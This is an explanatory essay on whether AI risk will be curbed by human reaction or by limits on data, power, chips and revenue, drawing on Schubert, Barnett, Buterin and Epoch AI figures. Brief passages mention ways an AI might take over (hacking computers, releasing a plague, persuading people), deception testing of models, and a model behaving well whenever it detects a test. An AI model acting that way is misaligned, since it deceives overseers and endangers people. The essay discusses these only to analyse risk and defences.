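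Their boldest predictions concern forecasting and persuasion. They say AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections. They think chance limits how well anyone can forecast, and that good teams are already near that limit. Scott Alexander objected that evolution never selected humans for forecasting, so we have no reason to expect them to be near any limit. They replied that human ability depends on training and tools, which keep improving, rather than on biology.

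They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. They discuss an experiment in which AI tried to talk people into giving a £20 bonus to charity, but they don't think it settles the matter, because people often give to charity willingly. By that standard, even an AI that raised more money than professional fundraisers would not disprove the prediction.

Neither prediction sets a deadline or says how large an AI win would have to be, so human success today would not confirm either one. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit they don't know how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as impatience or misjudging one's own certainty. A narrow win for AI would settle little, but they would have to give up the claim if AI repeatedly beat trained teams by a wide margin at forecasting elections.

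## The view that people react to danger in time

A third view is that worry about AI will lead people to act in time, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor rely mostly on obstacles that existed before anyone worried about AI. People who hold this third view can accept that the drivers are strong, but they expect frightened people to pass laws, spend money and build protection, and they think forecasts of disaster routinely leave this reaction out.

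### Sleepwalk bias

Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, named this omission sleepwalk bias, the tendency to predict disasters as if nobody will act to avoid them. Marx expected the ruling classes to do nothing to prevent a revolution, and later forecasters made similar mistakes about resource shortages and the year-2000 computer bug. Schubert thinks most of these dangers were real and that people escaped them through determined effort.

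He suggests two causes. One is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will interfere with it. The other is that people confuse warnings with predictions. A warning describes what will happen if nobody acts, while a prediction describes what will happen all things considered, including what people do about it.

A warning and a prediction can differ a lot. Suppose a disaster has a 50% chance of happening if governments do nothing and a 5% chance if they act, and that they are 80% likely to act. The warning is 50%, but the prediction is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50%, or 14%. Betting at 50% would show sleepwalk bias, and the opposite mistake is to treat 14% as the risk of doing nothing.

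Some of the bleakest statements about AI are warnings in this sense. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) predicts extinction if researchers build superintelligence with current methods, as Yudkowsky and Soares do in their book, but it adds that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert it. Schubert's criticism applies only to readers who treat these warnings as unconditional predictions.

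Schubert doesn't claim that people always react in time. One commenter under his post pointed out that the crisis before the First World War lasted more than a month and diplomats still failed to prevent it. Another said that only a representative sample of past warnings, which would be hard to gather, could show whether the bias exists. Schubert offers only examples, so sleepwalk bias is a plausible hypothesis that hasn't been measured.

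### How a prediction can defeat itself

A forecast of disaster can prompt the people who could prevent it to act. If climate scientists predict extreme warming and governments respond by cutting emissions, extreme warming becomes less likely and the forecast looks wrong. Schubert thinks this may be why people predict disasters instead of warning what will happen if nobody acts. Everyone expects somebody to act, so the warning wouldn't frighten them.

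*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* argues that climate scientists are in a difficult position, because an accurate forecast would account for the public's reaction, but publishing it might calm the fear that drives that reaction. The essay recommends giving two forecasts, one that assumes the world responds and one that assumes it doesn't.

A commenter there objected that a forecaster can usually allow for the forecast's own effect. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 60% if forecasters announce no risk, and falls by half a percentage point for every point they announce. Announcing 60% lowers the chance to 30%, and announcing 30% lowers it to 45%. Announcing 40% lowers it to 40%, so that forecast is correct. A correct forecast always exists if the reaction grows smoothly with the forecast.

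A forecast that stays accurate once people react to it may not exist if the reaction is all or nothing. Suppose legislators act only on forecasts above 50%, and their law cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 10%. Any forecast above 50% is then too high, because the law passes and the chance falls to 10%. Any forecast of 50% or less is too low, because without the law the chance stays at 60%. Politics can work like this because a law either passes or fails.

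So if a frightening forecast doesn't come true, that doesn't show the danger was imaginary. Schubert notes that reassuring forecasts can also be self-defeating, because people may stop working on a problem if they hear that others will deal with it.

### Barnett's argument about AI

Matthew Barnett applied the idea to AI in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023), arguing that many stories of AI catastrophe assume people will not pay attention. That assumption made sense when people imagined a small team whose program would go from obscurity to world domination in weeks or hours. But large companies now sell AI to the public, so people can watch it become more powerful and object.

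Many people reacted to the danger of AI in 2023. President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety, Britain held an international summit, and leading scientists signed a statement about the risk of extinction. Barnett stressed that this happened while AI was still fairly harmless and had barely affected the economy. He expected rules to become stricter as AI became more powerful, and gave a 60–90% chance that the United States would adopt sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models before 2035.

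Barnett worried more about bad rules than about a lack of rules. For example, in 1998 the US Congress made it illegal to bypass digital copy protection, even when nobody infringed a copyright, and some critics say the law discouraged research on cryptography. He therefore wanted people concerned about AI to put less effort into raising the alarm and more into getting the details right.

Several people who replied agreed that the pessimists had underrated governments. One of them, SammyDMartin, noted that Britain's new AI Safety Institute was already planning tests for deception, although nobody had yet shown that models would deceive their developers in the way researchers feared.

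Ulrik Horn doubted that the response had come by default. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, had funded work on AI policy for years, and Horn thought politicians might pay less attention without it. Barnett attributed the response mainly to impressive new language models, because of when the response came. Both explanations may be right, since politicians could have reacted to the models by seeking advice that the movement's researchers had already prepared. In that case, following Barnett's advice to do less public advocacy could weaken the response he predicted.

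Harrison Durland asked how often political talk leads to real action, and feared that measures on AI would arrive late, diluted or aimed at lesser risks. Barnett's evidence doesn't settle this question, because most of it was statements, meetings and plans. A later government can also undo what an earlier one did. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. This shows that the first signs of alarm are weak evidence of lasting rules, though it doesn't refute a forecast that runs to 2035.

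### Buterin's defensive acceleration

People can also respond by building defences. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves more than they help attackers. He calls this "d/acc", where *d* stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential, and *acc* for acceleration.

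He divides the technologies into four areas:

- Physical defence includes infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains fail, such as the Starlink satellites that kept Ukraine online during the war.
- Biological defence includes air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet light, tests of waste water for new pathogens, and vaccines that people can make locally within weeks.
- Cyber-defence includes security chips in phones, cryptography, and browsers that isolate programs from the rest of the computer.
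- Info-defence deals with cases where people disagree about who the attacker is. One example is Community Notes, which adds a correction to a social media post when users from across the political spectrum approve of it.

In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) matched three of these areas to ways an AI might take over. The AI could break into computers, release a plague, or persuade people to trust it or distrust each other.

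Several modest defences can work together where each would fail alone. Suppose each infected person passes a disease to three others. If air filters halve that number to 1.5, the epidemic still grows. If instead 60% of infected people stay home and infect nobody, the number falls to 1.2 and the epidemic still grows. Together the two measures bring it down to 0.6, and the epidemic dies out.

Buterin thinks people can steer the balance between attack and defence because it depends on which tools they choose to develop. Mountains helped Switzerland keep a decentralised government, while the open Eurasian steppe exposed its inhabitants to conquest. Technology can provide some of the protection that mountains do. He doesn't expect profit alone to produce the right tools, so he wants public funding for tools that benefit everyone. His best example is solar power, which became cheap because worry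 about the climate led governments and companies to pay for decades of research.

The objection he finds most compelling is that powerful AI may arrive before the defences do. He answers it with two temporary measures. The first is legal liability for the users, sellers and developers of AI, and perhaps also for the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks, which would give them a reason to secure it. If that proved too weak, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would run only with weekly signatures from three international bodies, which would have to authorise either every chip or none, so no government could quietly exempt its own military.

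That would give people more time, but it needs new hardware and an international agreement before the emergency begins. Buterin's examples of past success are smog, acid rain and the ozone layer, where people repaired damage that had already begun. He also thinks a hostile superintelligence might leave no survivors, in which case repair would come too late. The past successes show that people can steer technology, but they are weaker evidence that people will build enough protection in advance.

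Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, rejects another answer to the shortage of time, the "plan C" that Scott Alexander wants to keep open. Under this plan, safety-minded companies would get as far ahead as possible, pause just before AI becomes truly dangerous, and use their lead to make it safe. Buterin replies that this is functionally the same as a nationalist race, because both assume that the right people should get there first. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he adds that several laboratories following the plan would end up racing each other. He would rather spread defensive AI tools widely and divide a powerful model's files between countries, so that no single organisation holds all of them.

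### Four alarms from the past

Two dangers that people handled well and two that they handled late or badly show how much depends on the kind of problem.

Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would have treated 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and the date passed with only minor faults. But countries that did much less, such as Italy and South Korea, also had few problems. They may have benefited from repairs made elsewhere, or the danger may have been smaller than people feared, so it is uncertain how much harm the repairs prevented.

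The evidence about the ozone layer is much stronger. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to restrict the gases under the Montreal Protocol. The amount of CFCs in the air has since fallen, and the ozone layer is recovering.

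Governments also agreed on a climate change treaty in 1992, but yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher than in 1990. Cheap solar power may eventually reduce these emissions, though it comes too late to prevent much of the warming.

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared Covid-19 an international emergency in January 2020, but many governments waited until March to impose strict measures. If cases double every three days, a three-week delay multiplies them by 2⁷, or 128. Scientists had vaccines ready remarkably fast, within a year, yet the WHO estimates that the pandemic caused nearly 15 million excess deaths by the end of 2021. Buterin also blames the WHO for taking years to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air.

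| Danger | Visible early damage | Remedy | Who had to act | Time to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year-2000 bug | A few early faults | Costly but well understood | Every organisation with vulnerable computers | Years, with a fixed deadline |
| Ozone depletion | A hole over Antarctica | Affordable substitutes | Governments and a few chemical companies | Decades |
| Climate change | Gradual and hard to attribute | Expensive until recently | Almost everyone | Decades |
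| Covid-19 | Obvious within weeks | Masks and distancing at first, vaccines later | Governments and the public | Weeks |

People had plenty of time to respond to climate change, and the damage from Covid-19 was obvious, but both responses were inadequate. The number of actors seems to matter less than whether each gains by acting. A bank that repaired its own computers protected itself whatever other banks did, whereas a country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost and shares the benefit with everyone else.

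This fits Schubert's account of when people sleepwalk into disaster. He expects it when the disaster comes too fast or is hard to see coming, when voters have more pressing concerns, when people are in conflict or leave the work to others, or when the problem is harder than it first seemed. He lists human-level AI as a possible example of a danger that is hard to see coming. Four hand-picked cases can illustrate these conditions but can't show how often people react in time.

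### What the view requires of AI

AI resembles the ozone problem in that only a few companies build frontier models. But nobody has a safe substitute for those models, and a company that slows down alone risks falling behind its competitors.

To react to AI in time, people must notice the warnings. That is harder if dangerous behaviour occurs inside a company that keeps it secret, or if a model behaves well whenever it detects a test.

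The warnings must also arrive early enough. Governments agreed on a treaty on CFCs 13 years after the first scientific warning and two years after the report of the ozone hole. If AI causes irreversible harm less than two years after the first unmistakable warning, a reaction as fast as the one to the ozone hole would be too late.

Finally, action taken in time must also reduce the danger. A frightening incident might quickly lead to a popular law that covers the wrong models or that nobody enforces.

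## Larger models against limits of data, power and chips

How long people have to react depends partly on how long developers can keep building larger models. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard the research institute updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total. Developers achieved this by using more and better chips and running them for longer. They also needed more training text and electricity, and any of these resources could run short.

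A shortage makes AI less dangerous only if it holds back what models can do. Epoch AI measures what models can do with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, arrived in September 2024. Since then the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

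The latest scores don't show a slowdown. In Epoch AI's data up to 1 September 2026, the record is 162.5, set by Claude Fable 5 in June, while the trend line had reached about 165 by the end of August. But 162.5 is just inside the range the trend allows for, and twelve weeks without a new record isn't unusual, since two earlier gaps lasted more than three months.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures and found that progress had accelerated on three. The exception was a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. The other three emphasise mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check.

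The figures for capability are more recent than those for compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that there is little data on the training compute of closed models since early 2025. Compute growth could have slowed since then without outsiders noticing, but capability kept rising quickly even if it did.

### When the text runs out

The best-known forecast of a data shortage also comes from Epoch AI. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that people have published about 300 trillion tokens of text good enough for training, though the true figure could be anywhere from 100 to 1,000 trillion. (A token is a piece of text that averages about 0.8 English words.) These figures already allow for using the same text several times. They then projected the growth of datasets, partly from past growth and partly from the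 expected growth of compute, and found an 80% chance that models would use up the whole stock between 2026 and 2032.

The compute part of the projection works as follows. A compute-optimal model, which gets the best performance out of a fixed amount of training compute, learns from about 20 tokens for each of its parameters. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a dataset of *D* tokens needs

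*C* = 6 × (*D* ÷ 20) × *D* = 0.3*D*²

operations. Data therefore has to grow only as the square root of compute, or about 2.2 times a year when compute grows 5 times. For 300 trillion tokens the formula gives about 3 × 10²⁸ operations. Villalobos and colleagues put the figure at 5 × 10²⁸ and expected developers to reach it in 2028.

Developers often "overtrain", choosing a smaller model and training it on more text, because a small model costs less to run. Overtraining by a factor of *k* means using *k* times as many tokens per parameter, which multiplies the dataset by √*k* for the same compute. A factor of 5 should bring the shortage forward by a year, to 2027, and a factor of 100 by almost three years, to 2025. Villalobos and colleagues' more detailed projections gave the same dates. Meta overtrained one version of its Llama 3 model by a factor of 10.

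Epoch AI's researchers have pushed back their predicted date for this shortage before. In 2022 they expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. Then other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages can train a model better than curated books and papers, which made the estimated stock 5 times larger. Evidence that models can learn from the same text more than once multiplied the estimate by another 2 to 5.

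Progress would continue for a while after the text ran out, because developers could keep enlarging the model while the dataset stayed the same. Villalobos and colleagues think this could allow up to another hundredfold increase in compute before the gains level off. If compute grew fivefold a year, that increase would take just under three years.

### Rereading and rewriting

The years in which forecasters expected training data to run short have now begun. Leading developers keep the size of their datasets secret, so outsiders must judge the shortage mostly from experiments on small models. New writing will not solve the problem, because the web grows roughly linearly while training compute grows exponentially (*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, 2025).

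According to a summary in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training a model on the same text about four times works almost as well as training it on new text. Further repetition gave useful gains up to about 16 passes, and the gains ended at 40.

Later experiments were less encouraging. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained small models on 200 million tokens with no limit on compute. After too many passes over the data, a model with 300 million parameters began to overfit, learning the quirks of its training text and getting worse at predicting other text. Larger models barely helped, and with standard methods, one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

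Better methods recover some of the loss. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that strong weight decay, a technique that keeps a model's parameters small, cut overfitting by about 70%. It also finds that past a threshold that depends on the dataset, another pass does harm and a larger model is a better use of compute. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) gives a way to compare these options by converting each reused token into its equivalent in fresh text. But these methods add little to the estimate of 300 trillion tokens, because it already includes the benefit of reusing text.

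Developers also use AI to rewrite text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compared more than 1,000 language models trained on different mixtures of data. Training on rewritten web text alone was no better than training on the original. But with large datasets, models trained on one third rewritten and two thirds original text reached the same accuracy 5 to 10 times faster. If this held for frontier models, and the speed-up came entirely from needing fewer tokens, a model would need roughly 7 to 15 times less original text. With datasets growing by a factor of 2.2 a year, that would postpone the shortage by about three years.

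Text that AI invents from scratch did worse. Mixtures containing AI-written textbooks showed signs of "model collapse", in which models deteriorate because they learn from other models' output. Rewriting avoids this by keeping the original information, so it extends the supply of human writing without replacing it. Rewriting is already common, and the makers of Nemotron-CC, a large dataset, rewrote two trillion tokens, according to *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026).

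### Practice instead of reading

Reasoning models get much of their skill from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. This method uses little human text, but it needs tasks with answers that a computer can check, which helps explain why models improved so quickly at mathematics and programming.

Reinforcement learning has diminishing returns of its own. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), the success rate *R* on a set of tasks follows a curve that flattens as compute *C* grows:

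*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) ÷ (1 + (*C*mid ÷ *C*)^*B*)

Here *R*₀ is the success rate at the start, *A* is the ceiling, *C*mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 80%, and *B* is 1. It reaches 50% at *C*mid. Ten times as much compute takes it to about 75%, and ten times more than that takes it to only 79%. The researchers tested the formula on a run that used 100,000 hours of chip time, and a curve fitted to the early part of the run predicted the rest well.

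But the ceiling applies to one training method and one set of tasks. A developer who reaches it can switch to harder tasks and start a new curve, so the formula doesn't set a general limit on capability.

The evidence that data is a limit is partial. Small models get worse when they are trained too many times on the same text, but nobody has measured how much a frontier model loses because it lacks fresh text. The index has also risen fastest in the years when text was supposed to be getting scarce. More capable AI weakens this limit too, since AI does the rewriting of training text. A developer could settle the matter by training two otherwise identical frontier models, one with extra human text, and publishing the difference in performance. Without that test, the best sign of a shortage would be scores that stop rising on work a computer can't mark, such as legal argument, while they keep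 rising in mathematics and code.

### Why longer training runs stop paying

Developers have also scaled up by training for longer. Epoch AI estimates that the length of frontier training runs has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. This cannot go on for long, because longer runs have to start earlier, using older algorithms and chips.

Suppose a model has to be ready on a fixed date. Starting *T* years before that date gives *T* years of training. But the algorithms and chips available then are worse by a factor of e^(−*gT*), where *g* is their combined rate of improvement. The run achieves most when

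*T* × e^(−*gT*)

is largest, which is at *T* = 1 ÷ *g*. Epoch AI puts algorithmic progress at 3 times a year and the improvement in hardware per dollar at 1.35 times. That makes *g* equal to ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4, and the best length 8.6 months. With the uncertainty in those rates, it could be anywhere from 6 to 14 months. If runs keep getting longer at the present pace, they will reach the limit around May 2027, though any date from August 2025 to September 2029 is plausible.

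If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, training compute would grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year (5 ÷ 1.4). A thousandfold increase would take 5.4 years instead of 4.3. Developers could avoid that delay by using more chips at once. If AI sped up algorithmic progress to a factor of 10 a year, the best length for a run would fall to 4.6 months, which would tighten the limit, but only because models were improving faster.

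This limit is argued, because it rests on a cost model and nobody has observed training runs levelling off in length. It would be demonstrated if developers disclosed that run lengths had settled near nine months and growth in training compute had slowed to match. Its importance would still depend on whether the Capabilities Index slowed too, since the index could keep rising by 14 points a year.

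### Data centres and chip factories

Using more chips at once takes time as well as money. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 how long a developer has to wait as its total investment in computing power grows:

| What the developer needs | Size of investment | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Less than $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
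| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in computing power adds roughly a year to the wait. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, because they want to see whether each step earns money before funding the next, so longer waits delay every later step. Epoch AI calculated that a company on course for a trillion dollars' worth of computing power by 2030 would instead get there around 2035.

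So far the delay hasn't appeared. That calculation started with OpenAI's compute spending growing about 2.2-fold a year. By November 2026, OpenAI's spending was growing 3-fold a year and Anthropic's 4-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

Builders have also been quick. Using satellite images and permits, Epoch AI finds that a site takes about two years to go from the first land clearing to being able to draw a gigawatt, about as much power as a million American homes use. It also finds that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that serves as the standard unit. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* converts other chips into this unit by comparing how many 8-bit operations they can do per second.

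Plans for the next record-size site suggest slower growth. On a list from June 2026, no other site passes Colossus 2's present size until October 2027, and Meta's Hyperion reaches 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, which works out to a doubling every 11 months. But the same list gave Colossus 2 only 1.1 million, so such plans can turn out too low. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, so a large site could be missing from the list.

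Chip manufacturers have coped by getting more out of existing plants. In 2025 the shortage was in memory and in packaging, the step that joins memory and processor, rather than in processors themselves, according to a headline finding in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Shipments of Google's TPU chips, measured in computing power, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. The four-to-five-year wait for a new factory will matter only when manufacturers run out of such improvements.

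The evidence partly supports construction time as a limit, because people have measured the waits but not any effect on the growth of training compute or capability. Such an effect can soon be tested. If the record keeps doubling every seven months, the largest site will have about 6 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. If Hyperion sets the record with 3.7 million instead, construction will have slowed, and the index over the following year or so should show whether capability growth has slowed too.

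### Electricity

Many have warned of a power shortage. In 2025 Anthropic said that AI would need at least 50 gigawatts in the United States by 2028, where total electricity demand had grown by less than 1% a year for two decades. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, says AI's demand could reach 100 gigawatts by 2030 if the trend continues. All of American industry used an average of 120 gigawatts in 2025.

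The largest sites have kept growing despite these warnings. The record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Computing power has grown even faster because AI hardware becomes about 40% more energy-efficient each year. If the power supply stopped growing, developers could still increase compute 1.4 times a year by replacing old chips, but a thousandfold increase at that rate would take more than 20 years.

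The main obstacle has been connecting to the grid. Developers have responded by generating their own power, usually with natural gas. Elon Musk's xAI opened a 140-megawatt data centre in Memphis in 122 days this way, and air pollution nearby rose sharply. Ostrovsky thinks supply will probably keep up with demand, because electricity costs little compared with chips and anyone who can afford the chips can usually pay for power. Data centres could also draw less power at peak times. Cutting their yearly use by 0.25% this way would free 76 gigawatts of existing grid capacity, though Ostrovsky adds that they would already do it if it were easy.

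A single site will eventually need more power than any one plant can supply. The largest power station in the United States can generate about 7 gigawatts. The largest data centres are now approaching 1 gigawatt, and if their power demand doubles every ten months, they would pass 7 gigawatts in early 2029. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) extrapolates that the leading machine in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts and two million chips, and would cost $200 billion.

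Developers could get around limits on local power by spreading one training run over several sites. During training, a model processes data in large batches, and its parameters are adjusted after each one. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a method in which each site processes part of every batch, and the sites combine their results before updating the model. The report outlines a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. According to the report, developers will probably build multi-gigawatt sites before they try this.

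The evidence only partly supports the claim that power limits the growth of models. Data centres face delays in connecting to the grid, and local votes against them may add to those delays, but developers have so far found other sources of power. The clearest evidence that a power shortage was holding back growth would be idle chips. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI assumed that chips went into use three to six months after they were sold. If that gap grew to a year even though the buildings to house the chips were finished, power would be the likely cause.

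### A slower supply of chips

The computing power of newly sold AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The 2023 figure reflects a rush for Nvidia's new H100, set off by ChatGPT and GPT-4. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI says they are not statistically significant and may be due to a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Training compute has grown faster than chip sales because runs have become longer and the largest runs have used a bigger share of all chips. If sales contribute a factor of 2.5 and longer runs 1.4, the bigger share has to contribute about another 1.4, because 2.5 × 1.4 × 1.4 is about 5. This breakdown is rough because the figures cover different years. But extending a run beyond about nine months isn't worthwhile, and no share can exceed 100%, so over time training compute should grow no faster than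 the supply of chips.

The leading developers have room to grow for now. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers probably used less than half. The rest served smaller AI companies, advertising and recommendation systems, and other cloud customers.

OpenAI's computing power has grown about 4 times a year, while the world's total tripled in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% and both rates continue, their share after *t* years is

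20% × (4 ÷ 3)^*t*

The share reaches 40% after about two and a half years and 80% after about five. If Google, Meta and xAI expand as quickly, that leaves less time before growth hits the limit. If all five companies began with nearly half, they could double their combined share only once, which would take until about 2028.

After that, the leaders could keep increasing their compute fourfold each year only if the whole industry did. Chips give about 49% more performance per dollar each year, so spending would have to grow by a factor of 4 ÷ 1.49, or about 2.7, each year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, close to a fifth of current annual world output. AI revenue may pay for a few more years of expansion, but not on that scale unless AI itself makes the economy grow much faster. Epoch AI concludes that the growth of compute is "not sustainable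 unless the world fundamentally changes soon". It was more optimistic in its 2025 report on AI in 2030, commissioned by Google DeepMind, where it judged that developers could probably overcome each bottleneck.

Even then, progress would continue, because a constant budget still adds chips every year and each generation is better than the last. Raw computing power can also understate what the chips can do, because memory and the links between chips matter too. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in the year to November 2026, while raw computing power grew only 2.6 times.

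The evidence partly supports the shortage of chips as a limit. Manufacturers could not make enough chips in 2025, and the price of renting one rose by about 30% in early 2026. However, growth in chip sales began to slow in 2024, when the index began to rise faster. Either reasoning models made up for the slower supply, or the effect has yet to appear because developers train on chips bought over several years. Only argument supports the ceiling on the leaders' share, because they haven't reached it.

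The growth of the leading developers' computing power should fall from 4 times a year towards 2.5 times as they run out of other people's chips. If the index then rose by much less than 14 points a year, that would show that chips hold back capability. If it kept its pace, better algorithms would be making up for the missing chips, and a hardware shortage would slow AI only if it also slowed the research that produces those algorithms.

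## Investment and deployment against saturated demand and slow adoption

Developers can buy more chips only as long as somebody pays for them. The argument from market saturation is that this money will run short because customers will eventually have as much AI as they want. Developers' revenue would then grow more slowly, so investors would expect lower returns and put in less money. Developers would buy fewer chips, and models would improve more slowly.

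Saturated demand and slow adoption by firms and households are different claims, though people often merge them. Saturated demand would be a limit, because it would slow the building of better models. Slow adoption is more like a defence. If few hospitals use a faulty model, it can harm few patients, but its developer can still train the next one. Evidence of slow adoption is often evidence against saturation, because demand has plenty of room to grow if most workers don't use AI yet.

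Outsiders can observe most of the chain. Company filings and press reports show developers' revenue, their borrowing and Nvidia's chip sales, and benchmarks show how fast models improve. Demand is harder to observe, because revenue growth slows both when customers have as much as they want and when a developer has too few chips to serve its existing customers. The link from chips to capability is also uncertain, because models improved faster after growth in chip sales slowed in 2024.

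### Revenue

Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, treats revenue as the benchmark that is hardest to game, since companies that pay more for AI are probably getting more use out of it. Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, added up the annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year:

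| Period | At the start | At the end | Growth at a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.1 billion | $6.5 billion | 3.1-fold |
| 2025 | $6.5 billion | $30 billion | 4.7-fold |
| January to August 2026 | $30 billion | $105 billion | 7.5-fold |

The totals mix two accounting methods, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its share. Even so, the companies have grown faster than they had hoped. According to The Information, they had "optimistically" projected a combined $85 billion by 2027.

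You and Bye suggest that such growth may be a stack of S-curves, each rising steeply and then flattening as a product runs out of new customers. OpenAI's revenue was about $28 million in 2022. ChatGPT raised it to an annualised $1 billion in 2023, but in 2024 it only tripled. Around the end of 2025, coding agents became good enough to start another steep rise. If this is right, better models open new markets as old ones fill up, so saturation is more likely to follow a slowdown in capability than to cause one. It could still make the slowdown worse by leaving less money for chips.

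Growth has slowed since the summer, at least at Anthropic. Its third-quarter revenue was nearly $17 billion, 12 times as much as a year earlier, as Kitson (2026) reports in *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue*, but that comparison includes the faster growth earlier in the year. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in the first quarter and reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July. Three months later it was about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That rise of about 25% in three months would amount to 2.4-fold growth if sustained for a year, compared with 81-fold if revenue tripled every three months. Anthropic also returned to an operating loss, as Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

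This is the closest thing yet to a sign of saturation, but a chip shortage would explain it equally well. The Chinese news site TMTPost, in *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), reports that Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. About $5 billion of that went on short-term deals, which cost considerably more than multi-year contracts for the same computing power. A company with too few customers would have little reason to pay extra for chips at short notice, unless it wanted them for training.

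An earlier slowdown in Anthropic's revenue growth did not last. At the start of 2026, Epoch AI noted that growth might already be slowing, because revenue had been growing 7-fold a year since July 2025, down from 10-fold before. Revenue then tripled in a quarter.

### Users at home and at work

The number of users is growing much more slowly than revenue. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion across its products. Alphabet says its Gemini app grew from 650 million monthly users to more than a billion in the year to October 2026. Both companies' user counts therefore rose by about half. OpenAI's revenue roughly tripled over a similar period, so its revenue per user about doubled.

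User growth can't continue indefinitely. At 50% a year, OpenAI would run out of people on Earth in less than five years. A reader commenting on *Trends in economic inputs to AI* thought ChatGPT's free users were already near saturation, and put a soft cap on revenue at about $100 billion a year unless models improved significantly. OpenAI and Anthropic have passed that figure together, though neither has alone. But models did improve, so the forecast hasn't really been tested.

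Americans are still taking up AI quickly. Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) found that half of adults had used AI in the past week, based on a March survey of about 2,000 adults run with the polling company Ipsos. A separate poll, reported in SSRS's *Weekly AI usage up 36 million Americans in three months* (2026), put weekly use at 52% in February and 65% in May. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* found that the share of adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March to 19% in August.

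However, Ipsos' *Generative AI use is getting more mainstream in America* found that frequent use of chatbots was flat. The Epoch AI series is also hard to extend, because *Polling on AI usage* (2026) changed several questions in October and its highest answer is now "5 or more days". Any levelling-off will show up only in later waves that ask the same questions.

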